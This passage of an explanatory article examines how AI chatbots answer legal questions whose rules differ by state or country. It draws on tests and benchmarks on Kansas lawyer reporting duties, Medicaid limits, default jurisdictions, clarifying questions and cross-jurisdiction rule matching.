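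California had no reporting rule of this kind until August 2023. Its rule covers other lawyers' crimes and dishonest conduct, such as fraud or misappropriating money. A separate California statute requires lawyers to report certain events involving themselves, including being charged with a felony, but not every breach of the conduct rules. Some jurisdictions only encourage lawyers to report misconduct, according to Attorney at Work's *On Balance*.

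| Rule 8.3 | Whose misconduct | How serious | What the lawyer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA template | Another lawyer's | Raises a substantial question about honesty, trustworthiness or fitness | That the other lawyer broke the rules |
| Kansas | Any attorney's, probably including her own | Any misconduct | Of conduct that is misconduct in her opinion |
| California | Another lawyer's | A crime or dishonest conduct that raises a substantial question about fitness | Of credible evidence |

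The Kansas wording also changes when a lawyer must report a colleague. Suppose she learns that he ignored a client's calls for a month, and she thinks this broke the rules but gives no reason to doubt his fitness as a lawyer. The template does not require her to report him, but Kansas does, unless the information is confidential under Rule 1.6.

Kansas has a second reporting duty. Under Kansas Courts' *Rule 210*, in force since January 2021, an attorney must tell the state's disciplinary administrator about any act or omission that she considers misconduct. According to a practice note from the Kansas Judicial Council, Rule 210 has no exception for confidential information. Rule 8.3 does, and because a lawyer's own breach often happens in work for a client, this difference could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to report herself.

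### One answer followed Kansas, and two followed the template

ChatGPT quoted the first two paragraphs of Kansas Rule 8.3 correctly and observed that the wording was "not limited to misconduct by others". It never gave a plain yes, and it left out the paragraph on confidential information.

Claude wrongly answered that Kansas had no explicit requirement to self-report, on the grounds that Rule 8.3 concerned other lawyers. When the testers asked it to quote the Kansas rule, it produced a text containing "another lawyer" and cited that phrase as proof. The text matches, word for word, the rule in neighbouring Nebraska (Nebraska Judicial Branch, *§ 3-508.3. Reporting professional misconduct*). Asking for a quotation is a sensible way to check an answer, but here it made the wrong answer look verified.

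Perplexity also said no. It claimed that a Kansas Supreme Court decision had confirmed this, but did not identify the decision. Hoeflich presumes that Perplexity meant In re Jensen (2008), in which a lawyer had not reported himself and a disciplinary panel found no violation because he believed he had done nothing wrong. The lawyer in the test question believes he did do something wrong. If Hoeflich is right about the case, Perplexity found a decision from the correct state but missed the fact that decided it.

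None of the three mentioned Rule 210, and neither does Hoeflich's commentary.

Hoeflich faults Claude for inserting "another" and Perplexity for leaving its case unnamed. He recommends Badgerow's article, which he says answers the question with "reasoning AI is not capable of performing". The test cannot support so general a claim. It consisted of one question, with a follow-up to Claude, and the published account does not describe any repetition or identify the model versions. ChatGPT also noticed the feature of the wording on which Badgerow's argument depends. ChatGPT had probably looked the rule up, since its answer cited the Kansas courts' website, whereas Claude's answer had no references. The two answers may therefore differ because ChatGPT searched for the rule and Claude relied on its training.

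What the test does establish is that naming the state, even three times, did not guarantee an answer based on that state's rule.

### Another state's rule, or the same state's old one?

Claude's misquotation could have come from the ABA template, from a state that adopted it, or from commentary on the Kansas rule before 1999. One answer is not enough to tell which, and the remedy depends on the source. A chatbot that confuses Kansas with Nebraska needs to distinguish the two states' rules, while one that repeats an old Kansas rule needs a newer text.

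Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, designed a test to tell such errors apart. It uses Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, whose income limits differ by state. Feng asked 153 questions, covering three precisely defined limits (for pregnant women, infants and parents) in every state and the District of Columbia. The questions about each limit differed only in the place named. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered each question twice, without web access.

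Both models did badly on questions that made the place clear. They gave the right limit for pregnant women and infants in 48 to 68 percent of responses, and for parents in only 21 to 28 percent. Feng reports accuracy by type of limit, not by state.

Claude appeared to give another state's number on 10 of the 153 questions, and GPT on 25. These counts exclude wrong answers that Feng could match to the state's own limits back to 2018, or to the same limits calculated under another reporting convention. Counting every wrong number that was correct for another state would have given 37 for Claude and 47 for GPT. For instance, Claude gave 41 percent of the federal poverty level as Oklahoma's limit for parents, which matched Iowa's current limit but had also been Oklahoma's in 2018. Its answer of 218 percent for Indiana was Kentucky's limit and had not been Indiana's in any year Feng checked.

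Even those 10 and 25 matches don't prove that a model retrieved the other state's law, because a wrong number can equal another state's limit by chance. Chance matches would be a much bigger problem for duties to disclose. Medicaid limits take 30 or more different values across the country, but disclosure can only be mandatory, permitted or prohibited, so a model that wrongly says a professional must disclose will nearly always be right about some other state. To trace such an error to a particular state, a tester would have to look at details, such as California's 24-hour deadline for therapists or the list of people whom a Texas therapist may tell.

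Feng's repetitions also suggest that a second run of the Kansas test could have gone differently. GPT gave the same answer both times on 93 percent of questions, but Claude did so on only 77 percent. These rates don't apply directly to the Kansas test, because Feng's test used newer models under particular settings and its questions asked for numbers.

### Supplying the state's law helps, but unevenly

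A chatbot can search a state's statutes instead of relying on memory. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on housing law. Its Housing Statute QA dataset contains 6,853 yes-or-no questions from more than 50 US states and territories and lists the statutes that support each answer. The dataset draws on a database of eviction laws that legally trained researchers and students compiled by hand.

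GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answered 71.7 percent of the questions correctly when it received statutes that a search program had found. This was 23.5 percentage points higher than without the statutes, so its unaided accuracy was about 48 percent. Always giving the more common of the two answers would score at least 50 percent.

But most of that improvement did not require the state's actual law. GPT-4o-mini reached 68.5 percent accuracy when, instead of a statute, it was given legal rules that GPT-3.5 had written as ones that might apply. Real statutes added only about three points to what a model's general reasoning about housing law could supply. If many states share the same answer, a chatbot can do fairly well on a state-by-state test and still fail in the states that differ.

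Zheng and colleagues restricted each search to the state in the question, so the search program could not return another state's statutes. Their accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an unrestricted search would confuse states. Even with this restriction, a standard search program put at least one relevant statute among its first ten results for only about half of the questions. The main results pool all the jurisdictions, so they do not show where the model did worst.

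A yes-or-no format can also leave out a condition that a user needs. *DeonticBench* (2026), a later test that includes state housing law, has a question about whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in municipal court, and its answer is "yes". But one of the statutes it supplies allows a case to start in municipal court in districts where the district court does not operate, so a tenant told only "yes" might go to the wrong court.

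The best evidence on results by state comes from LaborBench, a set of questions about unemployment law in all 50 states. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) gives scores, averaged across several models, for systems that searched each state's code. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false positives and misses, ranged from 0.52 in Virginia to 0.81 in Arkansas. Adding the search also improved scores more for some states than for others. Users in Virginia and Arkansas can therefore name their states equally clearly and get answers of very different quality.

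Mistakes in the answer key cause some of the apparent errors in such tests. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), a statute-search system called STARA scored 83 percent on LaborBench, ahead of the commercial tools Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI. The researchers then checked its apparent false positives against the state codes and found that more than half of its apparent errors came from provisions the key had missed. Correcting for these raised its accuracy to 92 percent. Published lists of duty-to-warn states differ, so a 50-state test of that duty would need the same check.

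Local rules seem to be harder still. *CIVI* (2026), a test of chatbots that search the web for civic information, reports average accuracy of 65.6 percent on federal questions, 62.6 percent on state or provincial ones and 56.7 percent on local ones. The gap between federal and local accuracy varied widely by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.5 points lower on local questions than on federal ones, while GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on local ones.

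### Choosing the right rule is easier than producing it

Colombia has one national legal system, so a question about Colombian law leaves no doubt about the jurisdiction. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 1,042 such questions without giving them web access. They instructed each model to answer as an expert in Colombian law and to rely on Colombian sources.

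The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the right option on 90.5 percent of 305 multiple-choice questions. On 737 written-answer questions, no model scored above 0.451. This score reflects how closely an answer matches an expert's reference answer, mostly in its factual claims, so 0.451 does not mean that 45 percent of answers were right. Law experts who reviewed a sample considered 41.8 percent of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while an automatic judge accepted only 8.8 percent of them.

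Part of the gap comes from guessing. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest, its expected accuracy is

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

An accuracy of 0.905 then implies that *k* is about 0.87. For the weakest model, which scored 0.577, *k* is about 0.44. Guessing therefore raises the scores of weak models much more than those of strong ones.

Strong models benefit more from seeing the answer among the options. For example, one question asks what follows when a contract breaches mandatory rules, and "absolute nullity" is among the choices. A model could recognise this as a common principle in civil-law countries without knowing the relevant article of Colombia's Commercial Code. Another question, with no options, asks which article sets out the requirements for becoming a conciliator. The answer is Article 28 of a 2022 law, and the models'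 average score was 0.09. Similarly, in a question about a therapist's duties in Texas, the option "she may tell the police but not the victim" would draw attention to a distinction that a chatbot might never raise by itself.

An automatic judge checked 5,140 numbered legal provisions that the models cited in answers to 350 of the questions. It found that 53.2 percent were correct, 45.2 percent were real but did not support the claim, and 1.6 percent did not exist. People reviewed a sample of the citations and agreed with the judge on every one it had flagged. Because the models rarely invented law, a user who only confirms that a cited article exists would miss nearly all of the errors.

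The 45.2 percent may include citations to the wrong article of the same Colombian code, so it is not a rate of wrong-country answers. It is also an average across models whose rates of correct citation ranged from 23.1 percent to 90.3 percent, the highest being GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, but human reviewers found that it graded its own answers more harshly than most. All the models had to give a legal source, which may have led weaker ones to cite something when they did not know.

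Taking the majority answer from several chatbots would not have solved the problem. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, an average of 87 percent of them chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model. A Kansas lawyer who polled the three chatbots in Hoeflich's test would have found two answers that followed the template and one that did not.

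### Naming the state brings more advice

*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) examines whether chatbots give legal advice at all. Most US states reserve such advice for licensed lawyers, though anyone may provide general legal information. The researchers collected 65 court cases about people accused of giving legal advice without a license, in areas such as immigration and foreclosure. They turned each case into a conversation in which a user describes the problem and makes three requests. In one, a couple facing foreclosure asks which documents to file in court, then asks for help writing them and for legal authorities to cite.

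Each of 23 models responded to every conversation three times with the user's location and three times without it, producing 26,910 responses. An automatic classifier, which agreed only moderately well with human reviewers, found legal advice in 58.4 percent of them. Including the location raised the rate in 21 of the 23 models, by a median of 4.4 percentage points.

Escher and colleagues suggest that models become more willing to advise when users disclose more about themselves. A less troubling possibility is that models use those details to find the right law. Under the paper's criteria, a response counts as advice if it gives the couple specific authorities to cite, so a chatbot that learns they live in Ohio and points them to the correct Ohio statute would raise the rate of advice. The measure cannot distinguish that response from a confident answer based on the wrong state's law.

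The audit did not test the same facts in different states. The couple with the mortgage either lived in Ohio or mentioned no state. The researchers labelled each response for legal advice and for referral to a lawyer or other outside help, but did not record whether it applied the right state's law. Four practising attorneys also reviewed ten conversations each and found incorrect statements of law, but their more distinctive complaint was that chatbots failed to ask for essential facts, which a state's name does not supply.

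### What the place name leaves undone

Once a user names her state, a chatbot no longer has to guess it. In the earlier example of 100 therapists who named no state, a chatbot that always answered "must" was right for 60 of them. If all 100 name their states, a chatbot that answers each one individually has to get the correct rule for more than 60 to do better. Feng's two models would have failed this standard on most of the Medicaid limits. Recalling an exact percentage is harder than choosing among "must", "may" and "must not", so they might do better on duties to disclose, but none of these tests measured that.

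The place name does make an answer easier to check. A reader can compare "Kansas lawyers need not report themselves" with one short official page, whereas "Lawyers need not report themselves" is hard to refute because it is true under the template and in many states. The reader should open the official page herself, because a chatbot that relies on the wrong rule can also quote that rule. She should also look for other rules on the same subject, since she would not have learned about Rule 210 from even a perfect quotation of Kansas Rule 8.3.

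## Chatbots asked when no place is named

The Kansas and Medicaid questions specified the state, but a therapist who types "do I have to warn the victim?" often doesn't. The chatbot then has to ask for the location, answer in general terms, or use a default jurisdiction, the place whose rules it applies when the user names none. Wang and Suresh measured such defaults directly, but for countries rather than states.

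### Sixty topics without a country

Researchers wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". They chose the topics by reviewing legal datasets and international frameworks such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They then removed country names, statutes, agencies and local terms, and a bilingual researcher wrote each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese.

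The researchers tested four models from US companies (Llama-3.1-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three from Chinese companies (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat). Each model answered all 60 prompts in both languages under three conditions, for a total of 2,520 responses. The conditions differed in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. In the first, the researchers added no system prompt. In the second, they told the model to be a helpful assistant and answer "directly and concisely". In the third, they told it to give only its "single best response".

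A bilingual annotator read all of them without knowing which model had written which, and gave each response one of six codes:

- **US**, **China** or **Other**: the response relies on one jurisdiction, which it names or reveals through its institutions. A mention of the IRS, the US tax agency, points to the US.
- **Multiple**: it names two or more jurisdictions and does not treat any of them as the main one.
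- **Generic**: it stays with general principles, so the reader cannot infer a place.
- **None**: it refuses or goes off topic.

A second coder then coded 150 of the responses independently and agreed with the first on 125, or 83.3 percent. Two people who assigned codes at random would also agree sometimes, so the researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

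Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa of 0.78 implies that they would have agreed on about 24 percent of the responses by chance. The coding is reliable enough for the large differences the audit found, but a difference of a few points could come from the coding itself.

### What the models assumed

With no added system prompt, the US-developed models answering in English used a US framework in 29.2 percent of cases, compared countries in 35.0 percent and gave a general answer in 34.6 percent. When answering in Chinese, the same models used a Chinese framework in 42.9 percent of cases and a US one in 0.8 percent.

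| Condition | Models | Language | US | China | Other | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | US-developed | English | 29.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| No added prompt | US-developed | Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 48.8% |
| No added prompt | China-developed | English | 16.1% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 61.1% | 13.3% |
| No added prompt | China-developed | Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% | 0.6% | 18.9% | 17.8% |
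| One answer only | US-developed | English | 69.6% | 0.8% | 21.2% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| One answer only | US-developed | Chinese | 0.0% | 58.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 39.6% |
| One answer only | China-developed | English | 81.1% | 0.6% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| One answer only | China-developed | Chinese | 5.6% | 46.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 47.2% |

When the researchers demanded a single answer, the seven models together used a US framework for 74.5 percent of English prompts and a Chinese one for 53.3 percent of Chinese prompts. Comparisons between jurisdictions almost disappeared. But when China-developed models answered in Chinese, the instruction reduced the share of responses that relied on a single jurisdiction from about 63 percent to 53 percent, because many of their "single best" responses were general statements.

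The milder instruction, to give a direct and concise answer, also changed the form of some answers. When China-developed models answered in English, comparisons fell from 61.1 percent with no added prompt to 26.7 percent with this instruction, while general answers rose from 13.3 to 52.2 percent. A user who asks for a short answer may therefore not be told that the rules differ.

To measure how much the language matters, Wang and Suresh define two language gaps. The gap for China is

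Δ(China) = p(China | Chinese prompt) − p(China | English prompt)

where *p* is the share of responses that use a Chinese framework. For the US-developed models with no added prompt, this is 42.9 − 0.4 = 42.5 percentage points. In counts, 103 of 240 responses used a Chinese framework when the prompt was in Chinese, and one of 240 did when it was in English. The 95 percent interval runs from 17.1 to 65.0 points. It is wide partly because the group contains only four models. The US gap works the other way round, as the share of US frameworks in English minus the share in Chinese. Both gaps were positive in all seven models under all three conditions.

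A gap shows that language affects which country's rules a model assumes, but it doesn't measure how strongly the model defaults to one country. A model that assumed the US for every prompt in both languages would have the strongest possible default but a gap of zero.

These percentages are not error rates, because the prompts did not come from real users in real places. A US framework suits an American who writes in English, but a Chinese framework is wrong for a tenant in Chicago who writes in Chinese because it is her first language. Wang and Suresh worry most about people in her position, including immigrants and international students.

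### Three explanations that the audit cannot separate

Training text may lead chatbots to assume a particular country when none is named. Much of the English text on the web comes from the US, so a phrase such as "income tax" often appears near the names of US agencies. Chinese terms for public institutions may similarly appear mostly in texts about mainland China. Human feedback is another possible cause. Companies adjust their models to produce answers that people rate highly, which could favour American answers if most raters and product teams are American. A third possible cause is hidden localisation, in which a company's service adds instructions or routes a request differently without telling the user.

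The audit recorded only the answers of finished models, and a change of language can trigger all three mechanisms at once. The translation may also matter. The Chinese prompts use the simplified characters of mainland China, not the traditional ones of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and one prompt's Chinese term for "administrative reconsideration" is also the name of a procedure in mainland law. Some Chinese prompts therefore contained stronger clues to a country than their English versions did.

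Hidden localisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers ran Llama and the two Qwen models on their own machines, where no company could add instructions to a request, and all three showed the same pattern as the other models.

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", in 12 languages without naming a country. In the 11 languages other than English, 50 percent of responses gave the US answer, although it matched the correct local answer only 26 percent of the time. They also compared models before and after the later stages of training, which is useful for studying the effect of human feedback. In several model families, the versions tuned to follow instructions gave the US answer more often than the base versions, which were trained only to continue text.

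The later training therefore seems to add to a US default, though the comparison can't separate the effect of human feedback from that of the other parts of the training. Tuned models list more answers per question, and the American answer is the one they add most often. They gave the correct local answer and added the American one in 17.5 percent of responses, and replaced the local answer altogether in 6.5 percent. This makes the effect milder, since a Korean who asks for her country's phone code and receives both +82 and +1 can see which one is hers. The longer lists may also explain why Wang and Suresh found so few US frameworks in Chinese responses, because a list of countries counts as Multiple under their rules.

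Mor-Lan and colleagues also found that places with more speakers of a language received more attention. Answers in English over-represented the US and under-represented Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. If the same happened within the US, a therapist in Wyoming would get another state's rule more often than a therapist in California would. The study compared countries, so it can't show whether this happens.

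### Questions from real users

In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite questions in English that real users had asked chatbots. A judge model flagged about 9 percent of the answers for using US laws, institutions or norms when nothing in the question pointed to the US.

This is well below the 29.2 percent in the audit, but the two figures come from different kinds of questions. The answer to every audit prompt depended on the country, while the answers to many real questions, such as which foods are high in protein, hardly depend on it. Only 247 of the 3,077 questions in the dataset were about law.

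With web search on, the overall rate rose to only about 13 percent, and Gemini was the only chatbot that improved significantly. A search can find the current Ohio statute, but not whether the user is in Ohio.

### What the audit can say about duties to disclose

None of the 60 prompts asked whether a professional must, may or must not reveal a secret. The closest prompts were "Patient rights and informed consent rules", "Child protection and family services framework" and "Cybersecurity incident reporting obligations". An answer to the child protection prompt might mention mandated reporters, but the coding would not show whether it described their duty correctly.

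The prompts were also noun phrases, which invite an overview. A counsellor who asks "do I have to report my client's uncle?" wants a yes or a no. Her question might lead a chatbot to answer for one place more often, as the demand for a single answer did in English. Its details might instead lead the chatbot to ask where she is. The audit can't show which effect would be larger.

Another limitation is that "US" counts as one place. If the 100 therapists in the earlier example all practised in the US and a chatbot told each of them "under US law, you must warn the victim", the annotator would code all 100 answers as US, although the rule would be wrong for 40 of the therapists. Even a state can be too large for some legal questions. *Place Matters* (2025), a test of invented legal references, named the cities of Los Angeles, London and Sydney so that questions about planning or traffic could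 depend on local rules.

The codes also don't distinguish blended answers. If a chatbot merged several states' conditions for a warning into one rule and named no place or institution, the annotator would probably code the answer Generic, as they would a careful statement that duties vary. If the chatbot added "in the United States", the code would change to US, but the rule would still be a blend. To catch this, a coder would have to split the answer into parts, such as who must receive the warning, which victims count and how near the danger has to be, and check whether any single state's law contains them all.

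Wang and Suresh also had no code for a response that asks which country the user means. Such a response had to go under one of their six codes, so their tables can't show how often the model asked. Two of their three system prompts told the model to answer directly, which discourages questions.

### Models seldom ask

Other experiments did count clarifying questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 general knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. To illustrate one type of ambiguity, they use a question about when a television series starts, which depends on whether the user means the American or the British broadcast. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised between 60 and 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When asked the questions themselves, the models almost always answered. Even the models that asked for clarification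 most often did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions, and less often when the researchers supplied relevant passages.

The title suggests that the models can recognise ambiguous questions better than their answers show, but part of this apparent ability may be a tendency to call questions ambiguous, since most models were clearly worse at recognising unambiguous questions. The models tested were old by 2026 standards, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

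A newer model behaved similarly. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied research agents, programs that search for sources over many steps and then write a long report. The researchers removed one kind of information at a time from complete questions. When they removed the scope, meaning the time, place, population or field, GPT-5.4 asked the user about it in at most 1.7 percent of runs on any of three benchmarks. It stated an assumption in 5 to 43 percent of runs and otherwise did not mention the gap. When they removed all the important details together, it asked in 13 to 18 percent. GPT-5.4 can therefore ask, but it seldom does when one detail is missing, and the question about warning a victim may lack only the state.

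Removing a question's scope significantly lowered the quality scores in seven of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, while the citations supported the text about as well as before. In one case, when the surgery was left out of a question about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery, another agent, DR Tulu, wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs. An answer about the wrong state's law would also address the wrong situation, even if it was well cited.

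Legal tests have begun to look at this behaviour too. *DLawBench* (2026) simulates consultations in which some clients hold back information, and it counts "gap filling" as an error, where the model supplies the missing facts itself to complete its memo. *LexPilot* (2026), built from Chinese civil judgments, tests first whether a model notices that a crucial fact is missing, then whether it asks for exactly one such fact, and then whether it predicts the court's verdict. The same steps would work for questions about a duty to disclose, with the state as the missing fact.

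Companies can train models to ask for clarification more often. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that did so for 85.6 percent of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask in about 84 percent of all cases, including those with complete instructions. Judging when to ask is a separate skill. A chatbot that asked for the state before telling a neighbour that he may report suspected child abuse would delay an answer that is the same in every state.

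### Whether asking improves the answer

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, rewrote incomplete benchmark questions to include the missing context, without changing the correct answers. The models did consistently better on the rewritten questions. The researchers describe this as an upper bound, because the rewriting supplies exactly the right information without any of the difficulties of a conversation.

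*LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with details missing and a simulated user who could supply them. Of the trials in which an agent asked anything, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38 percent, and Gemini models asked too little in 31 percent. Agents often did worse than they had with complete instructions, and the researchers suspect that poor questions were one reason. If a lawyer asks about a client's fraud, a chatbot that asks which state she is in but not whether the client used her services in the fraud could still give the wrong answer.

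A chatbot's question can also change how the user treats its answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a chatbot for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. The chatbot asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering. Some answers broke a requirement shown on the participant's screen, such as a deadline for installing a lock.

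People who had answered the questions were more satisfied. They also spent less time reading, 55 seconds on average compared with 81, and accepted more answers without changes. Acceptance rose from 61 to 76 percent for correct answers and from 39 to 52 percent for faulty ones. People who had answered questions accepted more faulty answers when the fault was in the part of the decision that a question had covered.

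Suppose these rates held for the 100 therapists. If the chatbot doesn't ask for the state and always answers "must", it is wrong for 40 of them, and 39 percent of those 40, about 16 people, accept the wrong answer. If it asks and gets the rule right for 70, it is wrong for 30, and 52 percent of those 30, again about 16, accept the wrong answer. The chatbot would make ten fewer errors but mislead just as many people. Asking would still be worthwhile, because the number who accept a correct answer would rise from about 37 to 53. But the therapists it misled would have less reason to doubt the answer, because "In Texas, you must warn the victim" looks as if the chatbot has taken the user's state into account.

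The comparison is only an illustration. The 70 is invented, and a therapist who could lose her licence may check more carefully than someone choosing earbuds. But she would have to find and read a statute, while the participants could find each fault by looking at a list on the same screen.

### Stating an assumption or comparing places

Wang and Suresh acknowledge that frequent questions are tiring, especially for newcomers who may not know the institutional terms. They want a chatbot that answers before it learns the user's location to say at the start which country it is assuming. A therapist in Texas who reads "assuming you practise in California" only after four paragraphs may already have made a call based on California's rules.

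The results of Wen and colleagues seem to count against this remedy. In three of their four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it noticed nothing. But the agents chose when to state an assumption, and they may have done so mainly when the question was hardest to interpret. The scores also measured how well a report met the original need, with no credit for letting the reader see that it had addressed a different one. A fair test would give two groups of users the same answer, state the assumption to only one group, and count how many people in each noticed that the answer did not apply to them.

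A chatbot that writes "Assuming you are in the United States" is right about all 100 therapists but doesn't mention that these duties differ between states. It needs to name the state it is assuming, and often the profession.

A brief comparison is useful to the user even if she never replies. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. An answer that he "generally" has 30 days to file a claim fails because it gives a universal deadline without citing a place or statute. Refusing to discuss housing law also fails, because it doesn't help him. The recommended answer begins by explaining that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the forum.

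If a therapist asks about a patient's threat to a former partner, a chatbot could also explain that California requires her to act, that Texas lets her call the police but not the former partner, and that it needs to know where she and the patient are. The examples show her why location matters, so she is more likely to give it. But a hurried reader may follow whichever state's rule comes first. Listing all 50 states' rules would avoid favouring any state, but few people would read the list during an emergency.

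### Asking for a location or inferring it

*Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal question-answering system that has users select their location before it asks about missing facts. This adds one step, and users know what they have disclosed. It suits a service that handles only legal questions, but a general chatbot that required a location before every conversation would collect it from many people whose questions don't depend on it.

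A chatbot could avoid asking for the user's location by inferring it from an internet address, an account setting or earlier conversations. Ceron and colleagues warn in general terms that personalisation has to be weighed against the risks of profiling users or assuming too much about them from limited cues. A user would also find it harder to object to an inference she doesn't know about than to decline to answer a question.

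Inferring the user's location from an internet address may also lead a chatbot to the wrong state's rules. Suppose a psychologist licensed in Ohio is travelling in Florida and her client is in West Virginia. Her internet address may show only Florida, but she would name Ohio and West Virginia if the chatbot asked where she is licensed and where her client is.

Users who ask about confidentiality have another reason to prefer being asked which state they are in. A therapist who describes a patient's threat is already sharing sensitive facts about the patient. The name of a state seldom identifies the patient, but the precise location of a therapist in a small town might, if a company stores it with the details of the threat. The state is enough to identify the duties in California, Texas and Washington, so a chatbot doesn't need to record the town.

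## The same facts under three legal systems

A chatbot that compares California, Texas and Washington for a therapist has to match each rule to the right state. If it swaps the Californian and Texan rules, every rule it mentions is real law, but a Texas therapist who follows the answer will break the law by phoning the former partner. *CrossLex*, a benchmark from August 2026, tests this skill by applying the law of China, California and Germany to the same facts in everyday legal problems.

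The benchmark covers 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. The researchers wrote 385 sets of facts and built 6,149 questions from them, each with an answer and supporting citations. Legal professionals reviewed the issues, answers and sources. The questions name the places, so these results, unlike Wang and Suresh's, don't show which country a model assumes by default.

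### One membership under three laws

In one of the paper's examples, a 16-year-old buys a membership. Suppose her parents never agreed to it. Under section 6710 of California's Family Code, the contract is valid, but she can usually cancel it before she turns 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. Under section 108 of the German Civil Code, the contract takes effect only if her parents approve it, though section 110 makes an exception if she has already paid with her pocket money. Article 145 of China's Civil Code also requires approval, unless the contract suits her age and understanding. A Chinese 16-year-old who lives mainly on her own wages doesn't need approval.

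*CrossLex* has three tasks. In the single-place task, the model gets the facts and one place, and has to choose the right conclusion there. In the joint task, it has to choose the conclusions for China, California and Germany together, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. In the matching task, it has to assign each conclusion to its place, such as "She can cancel" to California. *CrossLex* scores the matching task separately for each place, and also counts how often a model gets all three right.

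The German and Chinese rules in this example are similar, so a model could easily swap them and still be right about California.

### How the combined score works

Models also have to cite the law behind their conclusions. The researchers compare these citations with the ones in the answer key, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the share of the model's citations that are in the key, and *R* is the share of the key's citations that the model gave. The combined score, which the researchers call Grounded Joint, gives credit for citations only when the conclusion is right:

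GJ = (1/*N*) × Σₙ [1 if conclusion *n* is right, otherwise 0] × F1ₙ

Suppose the key for the membership question in Germany lists sections 107 and 108 of the Civil Code. A model correctly concludes that the parents have to approve the contract, and cites sections 108 and 110. Half of its citations are in the key, and it cited half of the sections in the key, so *P*, *R* and F1 are all 0.5, and the model scores 0.5 on the question. If it had concluded that the contract already binds her, it would have scored zero, however good its citations were.

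Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all the single-place questions correctly, but its combined score on them was only 46.1 percent. A strict key may explain part of this. In the invented example, section 110 matters to anyone who paid with pocket money, yet the model loses credit for citing it. Still, a user who looked up Gemini's citations would often not find the provisions the lawyers had approved.

### Near-perfect answers, poor matching

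These are the accuracy figures for six of the 17 models that the researchers tested:

| Model | One place | All three together | Matching, all three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

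The researchers call the drop in the last column a "binding gap". They think the models have learned the rules but attach them to the wrong jurisdictions.

The joint scores overstate how well the models handle three places at once. Fifteen of the 17 models scored higher on questions about all three places than on questions about one, which should be impossible if they had to work out three answers independently. Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest, got 46.2 percent of the single-place questions right and 70.7 percent of the joint ones. The joint questions probably offer complete sets of conclusions to choose from. A model that can answer correctly for California can then rule out every set that gets California wrong, which may leave only one.

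The way the researchers selected questions also raised the scores. They kept a question only if three models, including GPT-5.5, agreed on the answer, which removed many questions that models would have got wrong. This also makes the low matching scores harder to explain, since GPT-5.6 is the successor to GPT-5.5, which had agreed with the answers.

### Did GPT-5.6 really mix up the places?

In the matching task, GPT-5.6 was right about China in 47.6 percent of items, about California in 46.6 percent and about Germany in 50.7 percent. It was right about all three in 43.7 percent of items, compared with the roughly 11 percent (0.476 × 0.466 × 0.507) expected if its errors in the three places had been independent. It therefore tended to get an item either right for all three places or wrong for all three.

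The published scores also limit how often it was partly right. Let *q₃*, *q₂*, *q₁* and *q₀* be the shares of items with three, two, one and no correct places. If all the scores cover the same items, then the three place scores add up to

3*q₃* + 2*q₂* + *q₁* = 0.476 + 0.466 + 0.507 = 1.449

Since *q₃* is 0.437, this leaves 2*q₂* + *q₁* = 0.138. So GPT-5.6 was partly right in at most 14 percent of items and got nothing right in at least 42 percent.

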